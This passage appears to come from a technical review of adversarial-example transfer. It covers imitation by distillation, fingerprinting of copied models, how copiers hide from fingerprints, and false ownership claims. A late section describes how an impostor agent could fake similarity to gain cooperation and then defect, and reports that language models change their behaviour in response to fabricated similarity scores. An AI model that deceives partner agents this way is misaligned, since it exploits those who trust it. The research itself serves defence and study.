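| Spoken words | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

Imitation reduced disagreement by 0.2 to 6 points compared with the better baseline. The empty signal often gave the best accuracy, so better performance after distillation does not show that an imitator has learned anything specific to its original.

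The two TinyImageNet rows suggest that imitation has little effect when the original's probabilities nearly match the true labels. The first original classified 99.98% of its training images correctly and with high confidence, so its probabilities gave the imitator hardly any information beyond the labels. Random distortions of the training images lowered the second original's training accuracy to 84%, which gave the imitator much more to copy. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary inputs, but excess transfer may well vanish for the same reason.

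When imitators did become more like their originals, they mostly copied mistakes. With the distorted images, their agreement with the original rose about 12 points above the best baseline on inputs the original got wrong, and far less on inputs it got right. In the Shakespeare models, the largest increases were about 10 points on inputs the original got wrong and just over 2 points on inputs it got right.

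Mason-Williams and colleagues explain this with the gradient of the distillation loss. For a wrong class k, the gradient with respect to the imitator's score is

p_imitator(k) − α · p_original(k)

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on copying the original. With true labels alone, α is 0 and training pushes the probability of every wrong class towards zero. Suppose instead that the original gives a photograph of a dog a 30% probability of being a wolf. With α = 0.9, the gradient becomes zero when the imitator gives "wolf" 27%. When the original is confidently right, its probabilities and the label push the imitator in the same direction, so copying adds little.

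They also planted a mistake by training a small language model on Shakespeare with every "the" changed to "tha", then used it as the original for imitators. When completing "th", the imitators that relied most on its outputs wrote "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times on average, while models trained on labels wrote "tha" 106 times and "the" 665 times. Imitators trained with α = 0.1 wrote "tha" no more often than the models trained on labels.

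Adversarial examples are inputs that the original gets wrong, so a bias towards copying mistakes could explain why imitation affects transfer more than it affects ordinary agreement. But the mistakes in these experiments were on unaltered inputs, and the imitators might not copy adversarial mistakes as much.

### From the imitator back to the original

An attacker needs adversarial examples that transfer from the imitator to the original. In translation experiments, Wallace and colleagues found more transfer in that direction than between independent models, although shared training sentences may explain part of the difference.

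Research on adversarial distillation provides more measurements in this direction. In this method, a small network learns to resist attacks by training on adversarial examples and copying the outputs of a large, robust network. A more robust original does not always produce a more robust imitator, and Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, investigated transfer as a possible explanation.

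For each image, they crafted one adversarial example against the imitator and another against the original. They counted the imitator's example as transferable if the original's output on it was at least as close, by KL divergence, to the original's output on the example crafted against it as to its output on the unaltered image. The original's label doesn't have to change. Suppose the original gives "cat" a probability of 95% on the unaltered image, 55% on its own adversarial example and 60% on the imitator's. The imitator's example counts as transferable, although the original's label is still "cat".

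Across 15 robust originals and ResNet-18 imitators trained on CIFAR-10, the share of transferable examples ranged from 15% to 98%. The imitators classified between 41% and 52% of images correctly under a strong attack. The correlation between the share of transferable examples and the imitators' accuracy under attack, calculated from the paper's figures, is about 0.90. The originals' robustness had a correlation of only −0.22 with the imitators'. The most robust original classified 73.7% of images correctly under attack, while its imitator classified 44.1% correctly, and only 20% of that imitator's examples transferred.

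Lee and Chung also trained imitators of that original on selected images. Training on the 4,839 images with transferable examples gave 44.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.1% for the other 45,161 and 44.4% for all 50,000. About a tenth of the data was almost as useful as the whole set, which suggests that transferable examples matter for passing on robustness.

This transfer is weaker evidence that the imitator has become like its original. The study has no reference models, so it doesn't measure excess transfer. The share of transferable examples also depends on how the original reacts to attacks in general. Originals with a low share tended to stay very confident on the imitator's examples, and they might have been just as confident on examples from any small network.

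In a follow-up, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) propose that transferable examples are scarce because the original relies on features the imitator can't represent. They used six methods to train 60 ResNet-18 networks to resist attacks, and found 5,217 training images that none of them learned robustly. For a much larger architecture, the number was 1,559.

Lee and Chung's theoretical model has two features, and the imitator can't use one of them. Some training images contain only that feature and random noise. If the original can use the feature, it labels these images confidently, and Lee and Chung prove that the imitator then memorises the noise to reproduce the confident answers. If the original can't use the feature either, it gives uncertain answers, which the imitator can match without memorising the noise.

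In this model, an imitator can reproduce its original's answers on the training images without learning the feature the original used to produce them. The result is only partly informative about real networks, because the model assumes that the imitator cannot detect that feature. It may still explain why ResNet-18 gained so little vulnerability from the vision transformer.

### Fooling a network it never imitated

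Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025), in *Teach Me to Trick*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to match the outputs of two originals, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet. They then used it to attack a third network, GoogLeNet, which it had never imitated. With the one-step gradient sign method, examples crafted on the imitator fooled GoogLeNet 86% of the time, compared with 76% to 78% for examples crafted on the two originals, separately or together, and 88% for examples crafted on GoogLeNet itself. With a ten-step attack, the rate was 95% for examples crafted on the imitator and 96% for those crafted on the two originals together.

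If imitation caused the transfer, the imitator may have learned non-robust features that all these networks find in the same photographs. Success against one network would then be poor evidence that the imitator had copied that network. But Pradhan and colleagues did not compare the imitator with a ResNet-18 trained on true labels alone, which might have done just as well. The changes to the images were also large, averaging about a tenth of the brightness range, and the headline results come from the training settings that transferred best.

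In the study, raising the distillation temperature from 1 to 5 usually lowered the success rate, for example from 95% to 85% with the ten-step attack. This fits Mason-Williams and colleagues' finding that higher temperatures made imitators copy less of their originals' behaviour.

Pradhan and colleagues also plotted the decision boundaries around one photograph of a cat. Close to the photograph, the imitator's boundary nearly matched GoogLeNet's. Further away, the imitator's "cat" region was small and almost circular, while the originals had large, irregular ones. A transfer test that made only small changes to the photograph would cover only the part where the boundaries agreed.

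### Matching outputs or matching layers

If shared features cause excess transfer, copying the original's representation should increase it more than copying its outputs. The results of Ojha and colleagues mostly fit this prediction. Layer matching gave a larger excess than output matching in five of their seven pairs, and contrastive matching did in six. The two widest gaps between layer and output matching both favoured layer matching, with excesses of 31.4 points against 17.4 and 17.5 against 7.5. However, the methods weighted copying differently, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

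An imitator that copies an intermediate layer can also use that representation differently in its later layers. Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to give the same answer when an image's colours changed. An imitator trained to match its outputs acquired much of this tolerance, keeping its answer for 82.1% of recoloured images, compared with 71.3% for a reference ResNet-18. An imitator trained to match an intermediate layer kept its answer for only 72.2%. Imitators that matched deeper layers were more tolerant.

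In the six-block Shakespeare models of Mason-Williams and colleagues, imitators that matched the original's fourth block disagreed with it on 24.1% of predictions. Disagreement fell to 20.4% for imitators that matched the fifth block and 18.2% for those that matched the outputs. Neither matching internals nor matching outputs is always better, and an imitator trained without access to the original's internals can still show transfer substantially above the level of independent models.

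### Excess transfer without shared features

Copying outputs can also make internal representations more alike. Ojha and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores the similarity of two sets of representations from 0 to 1. When a ResNet-18 was trained to match a ResNet-50's outputs, its intermediate layers also became more similar to the ResNet-50's, although training never compared those layers. The increase was larger than when training matched layers directly. When a ResNet-18 imitated Swin-Tiny, only the last layer, whose outputs it was copying, became more similar.

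In these experiments, excess transfer appeared where the representations had become more alike and was nearly absent between a transformer and a convolutional network. This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from very few pairs, and the CKA comparison and the adversarial test used different transformers. Copying the outputs could also have increased transfer and representational similarity separately.

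Two models can have similar representations and still give different answers. In a test by Stanton and colleagues, the CKA similarity between an imitator's representations and the original's was 0.89 to 0.94, yet the two models agreed on only 77% of test images. Starting the imitator from the original's initial weights raised CKA by about 0.01 and left agreement unchanged.

Imitation can also produce excess transfer without teaching the imitator any new features. In the earlier example, two car classifiers both detect the road, but hiding the road fools only the one that relies on it heavily. Suppose that one is the original and the other is a reference model. If an imitator learns from the original's outputs to rely more heavily on the road too, the attack fools the original and the imitator but not the reference model, even though all three detect the road. An excess of 9 points could come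 entirely from such changes in how heavily the imitator relies on each feature.

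## Adversarial examples as a test for copying, and how the test can be cheated

An average excess of about 9 percentage points is too small to support an accusation of copying. But the average combines different kinds of adversarial examples. Some fool nearly every model, some fool only the original, and a few fool the original and its imitators but no independent model. With enough examples of this last kind, the original's owner could test a suspected copy using only its answers to queries.

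Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, named such inputs conferrable examples and developed a way to find them. Their fingerprint is a set of these examples together with the original's wrong answers. If a suspect model gives the same wrong answers often enough, the owner concludes that it is an imitator. The same problem now arises for multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats training on a model's answers as one of the two kinds of unauthorised reuse that an owner should be able to detect.

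### Selecting examples that only imitators share

For an altered input x and a wrong label t, Lukas and colleagues define a conferrability score:

Confer(x, t) = Transfer(imitators, x, t) × (1 − Transfer(reference models, x, t))

Transfer is the share of models in a group that give x the label t. The score is the transfer among imitators multiplied by the share of reference models that don't give x that label. If an altered picture of a cat makes 16 of 18 imitators and 4 of 18 reference models answer "dog", its score is 0.89 × 0.78, or 0.69. An example that fools all 36 models or none of them scores 0.

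The owner has to try the examples on both imitators and reference models to calculate this score. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 of each on CIFAR-10, using the original's labels for the imitators and true labels for the reference models. All had the original's architecture, a small convolutional network named ResNet20.

The researchers then joined the 36 networks into one large network. Its output for a class is high when the imitators predict that class and the reference models don't, so an attack can follow its gradient towards a high conferrability score. Two more terms in the loss push the original's prediction away from the one it gives on the unaltered image and keep the imitators' predictions close to the original's. The owner then discards every example that scores below 0.95 on the local models. With 18 models in each group, one exception lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.94, so an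 example has to fool every local imitator and no local reference model.

The examples scored nearly perfectly on the local models used to construct them, but less well on new models. With changes of at most ε = 0.01, five new imitators gave the original's wrong label 85% of the time, and five new reference models gave it 42% of the time. At ε = 0.15, the rates were 98% and 75%. Lukas and colleagues suggest that using more local models would help.

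*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as choosing how far past the original's decision boundary to place a test input. An input just past the boundary is specific to one model, but a copy's boundary may have shifted enough that the input no longer fools the copy. Placing the input farther past the boundary makes it robust to such shifts, but it then fools independent models too.

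Even 42% is high for reference models, since random guessing among ten classes would match the original's label 10% of the time. Lukas and colleagues found that part of the reason was that many of their fingerprints paired similar classes, such as cats altered to be classified as dogs. Any network that misclassifies an altered picture of a cat is likely to label it "dog", whether or not the network is a copy.

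The final test used 100 examples on ten new imitators and ten new reference models. The measure of success was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen imitator scores higher than a randomly chosen reference model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The conferrable examples reached 1.0. An earlier method called IPGuard, which places its test images very close to the original's boundary, reached 0.63. Its examples succeeded on 17.6% of attempts with imitators and 16.3% with reference models, so they hardly distinguished the two groups.

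Ten models of each kind is a small sample, and later methods did worse in a larger one. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, tested five fingerprinting methods on 120 copies and 120 independent models for each original. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, their own method had an AUC of 0.893, and the four earlier methods, including IPGuard, had AUCs between 0.675 and 0.799. They didn't test conferrable examples, so we don't know whether those would still have scored perfectly on the larger sample.

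Lukas and colleagues repeated their experiment on 100 classes of ImageNet32, a collection of very small photographs, with several architectures and ε = 0.15. The table shows how often each model gave the same wrong label as the original.

| Architecture | Imitator | Reference model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 (same as the original) | 97% | 47% | 50 points |
| ResNet56 | 99% | 50% | 49 points |
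| DenseNet | 90% | 47% | 43 points |
| VGG19 | 76% | 34% | 42 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 97% | 61% | 36 points |

Every imitator scored higher than every reference model, but the lowest-scoring imitator and the highest-scoring reference model were only 15 points apart. An owner who knew the suspect's architecture could compare the suspect with a reference model of the same architecture, and the gap would then be at least 36 points.

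### What one answer is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports one explanation over another. Here it is the probability of the result if the suspect is an imitator, divided by the probability of the same result if the suspect is independent. Multiplying the odds of copying before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. None of the papers reports these ratios, but dividing the published rates gives them. In the table, a hit means that the suspect gave the same wrong label as the original or, in the last row, any wrong label.

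| Kind of example | Hit rate, imitators | Hit rate, reference models | Ratio for a hit | Ratio for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferrable, ε = 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 2.0 | 0.26 |
| Conferrable, ε = 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| IPGuard | 17.6% | 16.3% | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary, ResNet-50 to a distilled ResNet-18 | 52.0% | 44.2% | 1.2 | 0.86 |

If copying and independence seem equally likely at first, one hit at ε = 0.01 raises the probability of copying from 50% to 67%, and one miss lowers it to 21%. At ε = 0.15, a hit is weak evidence of copying because most reference models produce one too, but a miss lowers the probability to about 7%. Large changes therefore provide better evidence against copying than for it.

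Each ordinary adversarial example provides very little evidence. If the suspect is an imitator, one conferrable example at ε = 0.01 shifts the log odds, on average, about as much as 32 ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different datasets and kinds of imitator.

Multiplying the ratios across a whole fingerprint is valid only if the suspect's answers are independent of each other once we know whether it is an imitator, and answers from the same model are not independent in this way. If we multiplied the ratios anyway, a suspect with 85 hits and 15 misses at ε = 0.01 would face meaningless odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

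Suppose that half of all independent models give the original's wrong label on 20% of the examples and the other half on 64%, an average of 42%. The first hit has a ratio of 0.85/0.42, or 2.0. After a run of hits, an innocent suspect almost certainly belongs to the more easily fooled half, so the next hit has a ratio of only 0.85/0.64, or 1.3. If some innocent models scored 85%, further hits would eventually add nothing.

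The reference models for ImageNet32 differed in this way, with rates from 34% to 61%. The standard deviation between them was almost 10 points, compared with the roughly 5 expected if each had answered 100 questions independently at a shared rate of about 48%. The examples also resemble each other, and twenty altered cat images that all exploit the same weakness are closer to one piece of evidence than to twenty.

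It is sounder to count models than examples. Suppose an owner had fixed in advance a threshold that all ten imitators reached and none of the ten reference models did. Adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each group, a common precaution with small samples, gives pass rates of 11/12 and 1/12 and a likelihood ratio of 11. A pass would then raise the probability of copying from 50% to 92%. But if only one suspect in a hundred is an imitator, a pass raises it from 1% to just 10%. To support a stronger accusation, the owner would have to train many more reference models, and more test images would not replace them.

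### Evidence of descent, not of features

A conferrability score is better evidence of where a model came from than of the features it uses. The second factor in the formula gives a low score to examples that fool reference models, which usually include those that exploit a non-robust feature common to most networks. The remaining examples expose errors that imitators copy from the original and that other networks seldom learn from the data.

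Nakkiran's adversarial "bugs" almost never worked on a newly trained network, but conferrable examples, which are made in a similar way, do work if the network learned from the original's answers. Imitators therefore seem to inherit some peculiarities of the original's decision boundary along with the features that every network finds. The two kinds of example aren't equivalent, though, since conferrable ones also fooled new reference models 42% of the time.

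A high score is also weak evidence of how closely two models match inside. On ImageNet32, Lukas and colleagues made copies by slightly retraining the original's weights. These copies kept nearly all of the original's internals and scored 100%. A MobileNetV2 trained from scratch on the original's labels scored 97%, although it had a different architecture and so could not have had the same weights. Conversely, a reference model with the original's architecture and training images scored only 47%, though it probably shares many of the original's features.

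### How an imitator can hide

Lukas and colleagues tried to defeat their own test, and many attempts failed. The fingerprint survived pruning, which removes the smallest weights, unless the pruning also ruined the model's accuracy. It also survived when the imitator's owner had true labels for up to half of the training images, and it survived the extraction methods of Papernot and colleagues and of Jagielski and colleagues.

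Adversarial training defeated the test. An imitator trained on adversarial examples to resist attacks gave the original's wrong label on only 15% of the conferrable examples at ε = 0.025, below the 75% needed to count as a copy. It classified 89.75% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 89.22% for an imitator without adversarial training and 89.30% for the original. Hiding the copy therefore didn't reduce accuracy, though it took extra computation.

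A second way to evade the test was to start from a network already trained on other images. When Lukas and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet32 and taught it the original's labels for CIFAR-10 images, the fingerprint disappeared. They think the pretrained network needed so little further training that it never picked up the original's peculiarities. The fingerprint survived when they used a different collection of images for the second step.

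An imitator trained to evade the test can look less like a copy than an independent model does. At ε = 0.025, the average reference model gave the original's wrong label more than 50% of the time, compared with 15% for the adversarially trained imitator. Geng and colleagues found the same reversal with earlier fingerprints. For adversarially trained copies on CIFAR-10, the four earlier methods had AUCs from 0.025 to 0.531. An AUC of 0.025 means that the copies nearly always scored below the independent models. An investigator could treat an unusually low score as suspicious, but an independent model trained to resist attacks would probably score low too.

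Geng and colleagues tried to close this gap by selecting test inputs using nine copies of the original, three of them adversarially trained, and nine independent models. Lukas and colleagues had suggested something similar. Geng and colleagues also placed each input near the point where the boundaries of all the classes meet, and grouped the inputs in fives so that a suspect model has to reproduce a pattern of answers.

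With these changes, the AUC for adversarially trained copies on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.929. On harder images it was only 0.758 for CIFAR-100 and 0.545 for Tiny-ImageNet, the latter hardly better than guessing. No method worked well on every dataset, and on MNIST digits one of the older methods did better than this one, with 0.946 against 0.704.

The ratios for misses in the earlier table assume that copiers don't try to hide. Once a copier knows about the test, a low score may come from either an independent model or a disguised copy, so the ratio of 0.26 for a miss no longer applies.

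### How an innocent model can look copied

An owner can also cheat. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, studied disputes in which an accuser submits a model and a set of test inputs with wrong labels, and a judge checks whether the suspect's model gives those labels. The inputs are supposed to work only on the accuser's model and its copies, but a dishonest accuser can submit adversarial examples that work on almost every model.

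A dishonest accuser can cheat the test with a small change to the procedure for conferrable examples. An honest owner adjusts each image so that imitators misclassify it and reference models don't. The dishonest accuser also trains reference models, but adjusts the images until those models misclassify them too. If ten independent networks misclassify the images, an eleventh that the accuser has never seen probably will as well.

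Liu, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the accuser's task hard. The accuser had to register the model and the test inputs with a timestamp before the suspect's model existed, and so could not tailor the inputs to it. However, the accuser had training data of the same kind as the suspect's. The researchers used 100 test images and allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, which left the pictures easy to recognise.

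The judge's decision depends on a threshold, which the researchers considered setting in three ways. The lenient threshold is the highest score of any independent model in the judge's own trials, and the strict one is the lowest score of any copy in those trials. The middle one, which the researchers consider the most realistic, is an average over both groups. The table gives the thresholds for conferrable examples and the scores of innocent models under attack. In each case, the accuser's and the suspect's models had different training data and, where the researchers could tell, different architectures.

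| Task | Lenient threshold | Middle threshold | Strict threshold | Innocent model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28.0% | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 14.0% | 30.0% | 46.0% | 72.6% |
| Face attributes, Amazon Rekognition | 21.0% | 28.5% | 36.0% | 68.4% |

The test would have wrongly identified all three models as copies, even under the strict threshold. Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that describes faces in uploaded pictures, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues had no access to its weights or training data. They trained a ResNet-18 on a public collection of celebrity photographs, along with two independent models to make the examples transfer better. Generating the 100 false test images took about nine minutes on one graphics processor.

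The Rekognition result is a little less striking than it looks. The task had only two labels, so a model that makes any error automatically gives the same wrong label as the accuser's model. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't have this weakness. Its score rose to 98.0% when the two models had the same architecture and 99.0% when they had the same training data.

The accuser's model can also be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75.0% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86.3% accuracy under the middle threshold. Under the same threshold, the attack also worked on all five of the other ownership tests tried. Four of those tests use watermarks, which are odd responses to secret inputs that the owner builds into a model or its answers. Strict thresholds stopped the attack in some cases. One watermark's strict threshold was 100% on two of the three tasks, which the attack never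 reached. Another's was 76% on CIFAR-10, and the innocent model scored only 69.3% when it differed from the accuser's model in both architecture and training data. The strict threshold for conferrable examples on CIFAR-10 also stopped the attack when the accuser's model was only 80% accurate.

### Remedies for false accusations

Liu, Zhang and colleagues discuss several remedies. An accuser could prove cryptographically that it followed the procedure, but the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which would take a huge amount of computation. An option that takes less computation is for the judge to train several independent models and try the accuser's inputs on them. If the inputs make all of these models look stolen, the judge rejects the claim. An accuser might still query the judge's models and design inputs that don't make them look stolen, so the judge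 would have to limit how many claims each accuser can bring.

This check also depends on the timestamp, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with one. Without it, the accuser can query the suspect's model first and then build examples that fool it but not other independent models. Those examples would pass the judge's check because they are effectively conferrable examples, with the suspect's model in place of the imitations.

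The judge could instead generate the test inputs. This is practical for a fingerprint because the judge can wait until a dispute arises and then generate them from the accuser's registered model. This prevents the accuser from choosing the inputs and the suspect from seeing them in advance.

A company can also use adversarial training to protect its own model from false claims in advance. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this lowered the innocent model's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is below the middle threshold. The model's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 83.1%, and adversarial training generally takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. Lukas and colleagues' successful imitator used the same method to hide. If many companies adopted it, the test would become useless against real copies.

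False claims of copying are possible even when the test doesn't rely on misclassified images. Some fingerprints compare two models' outputs on chosen inputs and treat similar outputs as evidence of copying. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attacked these by running the gradient sign method backwards, which lowers the loss and makes each image unusually easy to classify. All good models then give nearly the same confident, correct answer. With one fingerprint for dog-breed classifiers, the average distance between the original and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies had an average distance of 0.108, so the independent models now appeared closer to the original than the copies did.

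Their remedy is to have the owner register a small logo made of 256 black or white squares, then alter the test images until the original model's responses reproduce the logo. A suspect counts as a copy only if its responses get at least 176 of the squares right, which random responses would do less than once in a billion tries. An accuser would therefore need examples that push unrelated models towards 256 particular results, which resembles targeted transfer and is much harder than causing errors of any kind.

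In tests by Shao and colleagues, this method recognised all 48 copies and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models. IPGuard raised false alarms in 30.6% of the same comparisons, even though no one was trying to cheat. When Shao and colleagues added independent networks to the optimisation, as a dishonest accuser would, the match with other independent models hardly changed. However, in two thirds of the 144 comparisons, the independent model came from an original trained on different photographs (flowers instead of dogs, or the reverse). In the rest, it came from an original with a different architecture. An honest competitor with the same architecture and similar data would be harder to distinguish from a copy. The figure of one in a billion also assumes that no one has optimised the responses.

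### Agents that cooperate with their own kind

An agent seeking cooperation may want to look the same as another agent, whereas the suspect in an ownership dispute wants to look different from the original. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studied this possibility using the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player 1 point more whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

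Oesterheld and colleagues changed the game so that each side submits a policy, and each policy receives a number that measures how different the two policies are. A simple policy cooperates if the number is at most some threshold and defects otherwise. Suppose both sides submit a threshold of 1, and the number is the gap between their thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The policies are identical, so the number never exceeds 1, and both sides always cooperate and get a payoff of 3.

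If one side lowers its threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the number becomes 0.1 plus the noise. The changed policy then defects 20% of the time and the other policy 10%. The changed policy's average payoff is 3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.9, which is less than 3. Becoming slightly less cooperative also makes it visibly different, and the other side's response lowers the changed policy's payoff by more than the defection raises it.

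The researchers also trained neural networks to play a more complex version. Networks that first learned to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents then reached partial cooperation with each other in 26 of 28 runs. Without that preparation, training generally ended in mutual defection.

All of this assumes the number is credible. If an impostor can appear similar and then defect, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. Suppose the impostor passes with probability p, and both players defect when it fails. Its average payoff is 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which exceeds the 3 from honest cooperation when p is above two thirds. An agent that could never pass honestly would otherwise get 1, so it gains from any chance of passing. For the partner, cooperating with everyone who passes is better than mutual defection only if more than a third of those who pass are genuine.

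Oesterheld and colleagues measured similarity by the average distance between the two networks' outputs over a fixed distribution of inputs, with noise added. They did not use adversarial examples, so how a transfer test would work in their setting is inferred here from research on copied models.

That research suggests an imitator would have a good chance of passing. In Lukas and colleagues' final test, all ten ordinary imitators scored above all the reference models. An impostor could learn from an agent's answers until it shared the agent's conferrable errors, then add a rule to defect whenever its partner cooperates with similar agents. The test would correctly identify the impostor as descended from the agent, but cooperating on that basis would be a mistake, because cooperation should depend on how the two agents make this particular decision. The measure in *Similarity-based cooperative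 equilibrium* is meant to concern that decision.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, almost any outcome can be stable as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes heavily favour one side. Guaranteeing equal payoffs in games like this one requires a symmetric measure, among other conditions. Transfer rates often differ by direction, so two agents using a transfer test would have to combine the rates from both directions.

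Current language models may be easy to mislead with a false similarity score. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six of the nine always defected at a stated similarity of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the shift to cooperation had happened by 80%. In a further test, they told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score. Of the other four, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated such scores as noise, though they sometimes cooperated at 100%.

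Kundu and colleagues also had models judge their own similarity to another model by reading its answers and reasoning on a very hard exam. The models rated themselves as much more similar than their answers were. They almost always defected when the similarity score was based on how often their answers agreed, but cooperated far more often when it was based on their own judgement. The researchers warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with fabricated scores.

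The agent that wants to pass therefore shouldn't choose the test inputs. It would pick easy inputs on which all competent models agree, as in the attack by Shao and colleagues, or adversarial examples that fool everyone. A fixed public list is no better, because an impostor could memorise the right answers. Each agent should choose the inputs for testing the other, or a mediator that neither side controls should choose them. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine such a mediator as one source of the similarity signal. Whoever chooses should draw new inputs after both agents have committed to their policies, and should include decisions like the one the agents are about to make.

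An impostor might also recognise the test inputs and treat them differently, for example by forwarding them to the agent it imitates and repeating the answers. Lukas and colleagues trained a detector on common kinds of adversarial example and found that it identified conferrable ones with an AUC of only 0.67 at changes of up to 0.025, though larger changes were easier to detect. Small changes therefore make this cheating harder, but they also make a genuine relative more likely to fail the test.

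## Transfer compared with direct measurements of internal representations

Researchers who have the weights of two models can run the same images through both and compare the activity of their hidden layers, rather than infer their features from shared errors. Several research groups have compared such measurements with adversarial transfer. Their results agree only partly, and some of the disagreement comes from how they measured similarity.

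### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers can't compare two hidden layers neuron by neuron, because the twelfth neuron in one network needn't correspond to the twelfth in another, and the layers may differ in size. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Ojha and colleagues used on their imitators, instead gives a high score when images with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other.

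To calculate it, put one network's representations in a table X with one row per image, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the other network to get Y. Then K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of images in the first network, L = YYᵀ contains those in the second, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

with each sum running over all pairs of images i and j. If one reads K and L as long lists of numbers, this is the cosine of the angle between the lists, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Four images and two neurons are enough to show which differences the score ignores.

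| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | CKA with network A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 1 |
| A rotated by 90 degrees | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| A doubled | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, −2) | 1 |
| A with the second number tripled | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, −3) | 0.78 |

Rotating or doubling the representation, reordering its neurons, or adding a constant to each neuron leaves the score at 1. Tripling one neuron's values lowers the score to 40 / √(8 × 328), or about 0.78, because the dot products among images 3 and 4 grow from ±1 to ±9 while the others stay the same.

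A network with the tripled numbers could still match network A's output on every input, if its next layer divided them by 3. All adversarial examples would then transfer between the two networks, even though their CKA would be only 0.78. The researchers who proposed CKA for neural networks accepted this because, as Klabunde and colleagues explain, a measure that ignored every invertible linear transformation would treat almost any two representations as equivalent whenever a layer had more neurons than there were test images.

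CKA can also be high when two networks differ in a way that affects transfer. Suppose both networks encode whether an image shows an animal, as +3 or −3. The first also encodes fur texture as +1 or −1, while the second encodes background brightness as +1 or −1. If the three properties vary independently, the CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99, because the large shared feature dominates the dot products. An attack on fur texture could still change the first network's answer but not the second's.

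### Why adversarial transfer is a functional measure

In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues separate representational measures, which compare activity in intermediate layers, from functional measures, which compare outputs. They count adversarial transfer as a functional measure. An attacker needs one model's gradients to craft the adversarial examples, but the test compares only the two models' outputs.

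Outputs are easier to compare than hidden layers because each output, such as the score for "dog", means the same thing in both models. Nobody has to decide which rotations or reorderings to ignore. A measure that ignored reorderings of the outputs would treat a model that is certain of "dog" as identical to one that is certain of "cat".

The survey also describes ModelDiff, a finer version of the transfer test. For each adversarial example, ModelDiff measures how far a model's output probabilities move from those for the unaltered image. It does this for both models on the same examples and compares the two lists of distances. Two models can score highly if the same images shift their outputs to a similar degree, even if neither model's predicted label changes.

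Klabunde and colleagues conclude that functional and representational scores need not correlate, so high transfer with low CKA is not a contradiction.

### Transfer among 69 image classifiers

The largest study to use transfer as a measure of similarity is by Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*. They took 69 ImageNet classifiers from a public library, all with accuracies between 79% and 83%, and left out any that had learned from another model. They attacked each one with projected gradient descent, which repeats small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a limit, here 8/255 per pixel. For two networks A and B, they tested only images that both classified correctly, and defined the similarity as

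SAT(A, B) = log(100 × (r_AB + r_BA) / 2)

where r_AB is the share of A's adversarial examples that B misclassifies, and r_BA is the share in the other direction. A tiny minimum value prevents the logarithm of zero. If 40% of examples transfer one way and 20% the other, the average is 30% and the score is 3.4. Perfect transfer gives 4.6. The score has no direction, so it hides cases where examples transfer well one way only.

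The networks had all learned from the same photographs and were about equally accurate, but most pairs shared few adversarial examples. Hwang and colleagues compared this with transfer between networks of the same architecture. The percentages in the table are their average scores converted back into transfer rates.

| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | Small vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
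| Starting weights | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Optimisation settings, such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
| Training method, such as how the images are distorted | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |
| Architecture (average over all 69 networks) | 2.73 (15%) | 2.73 (15%) |

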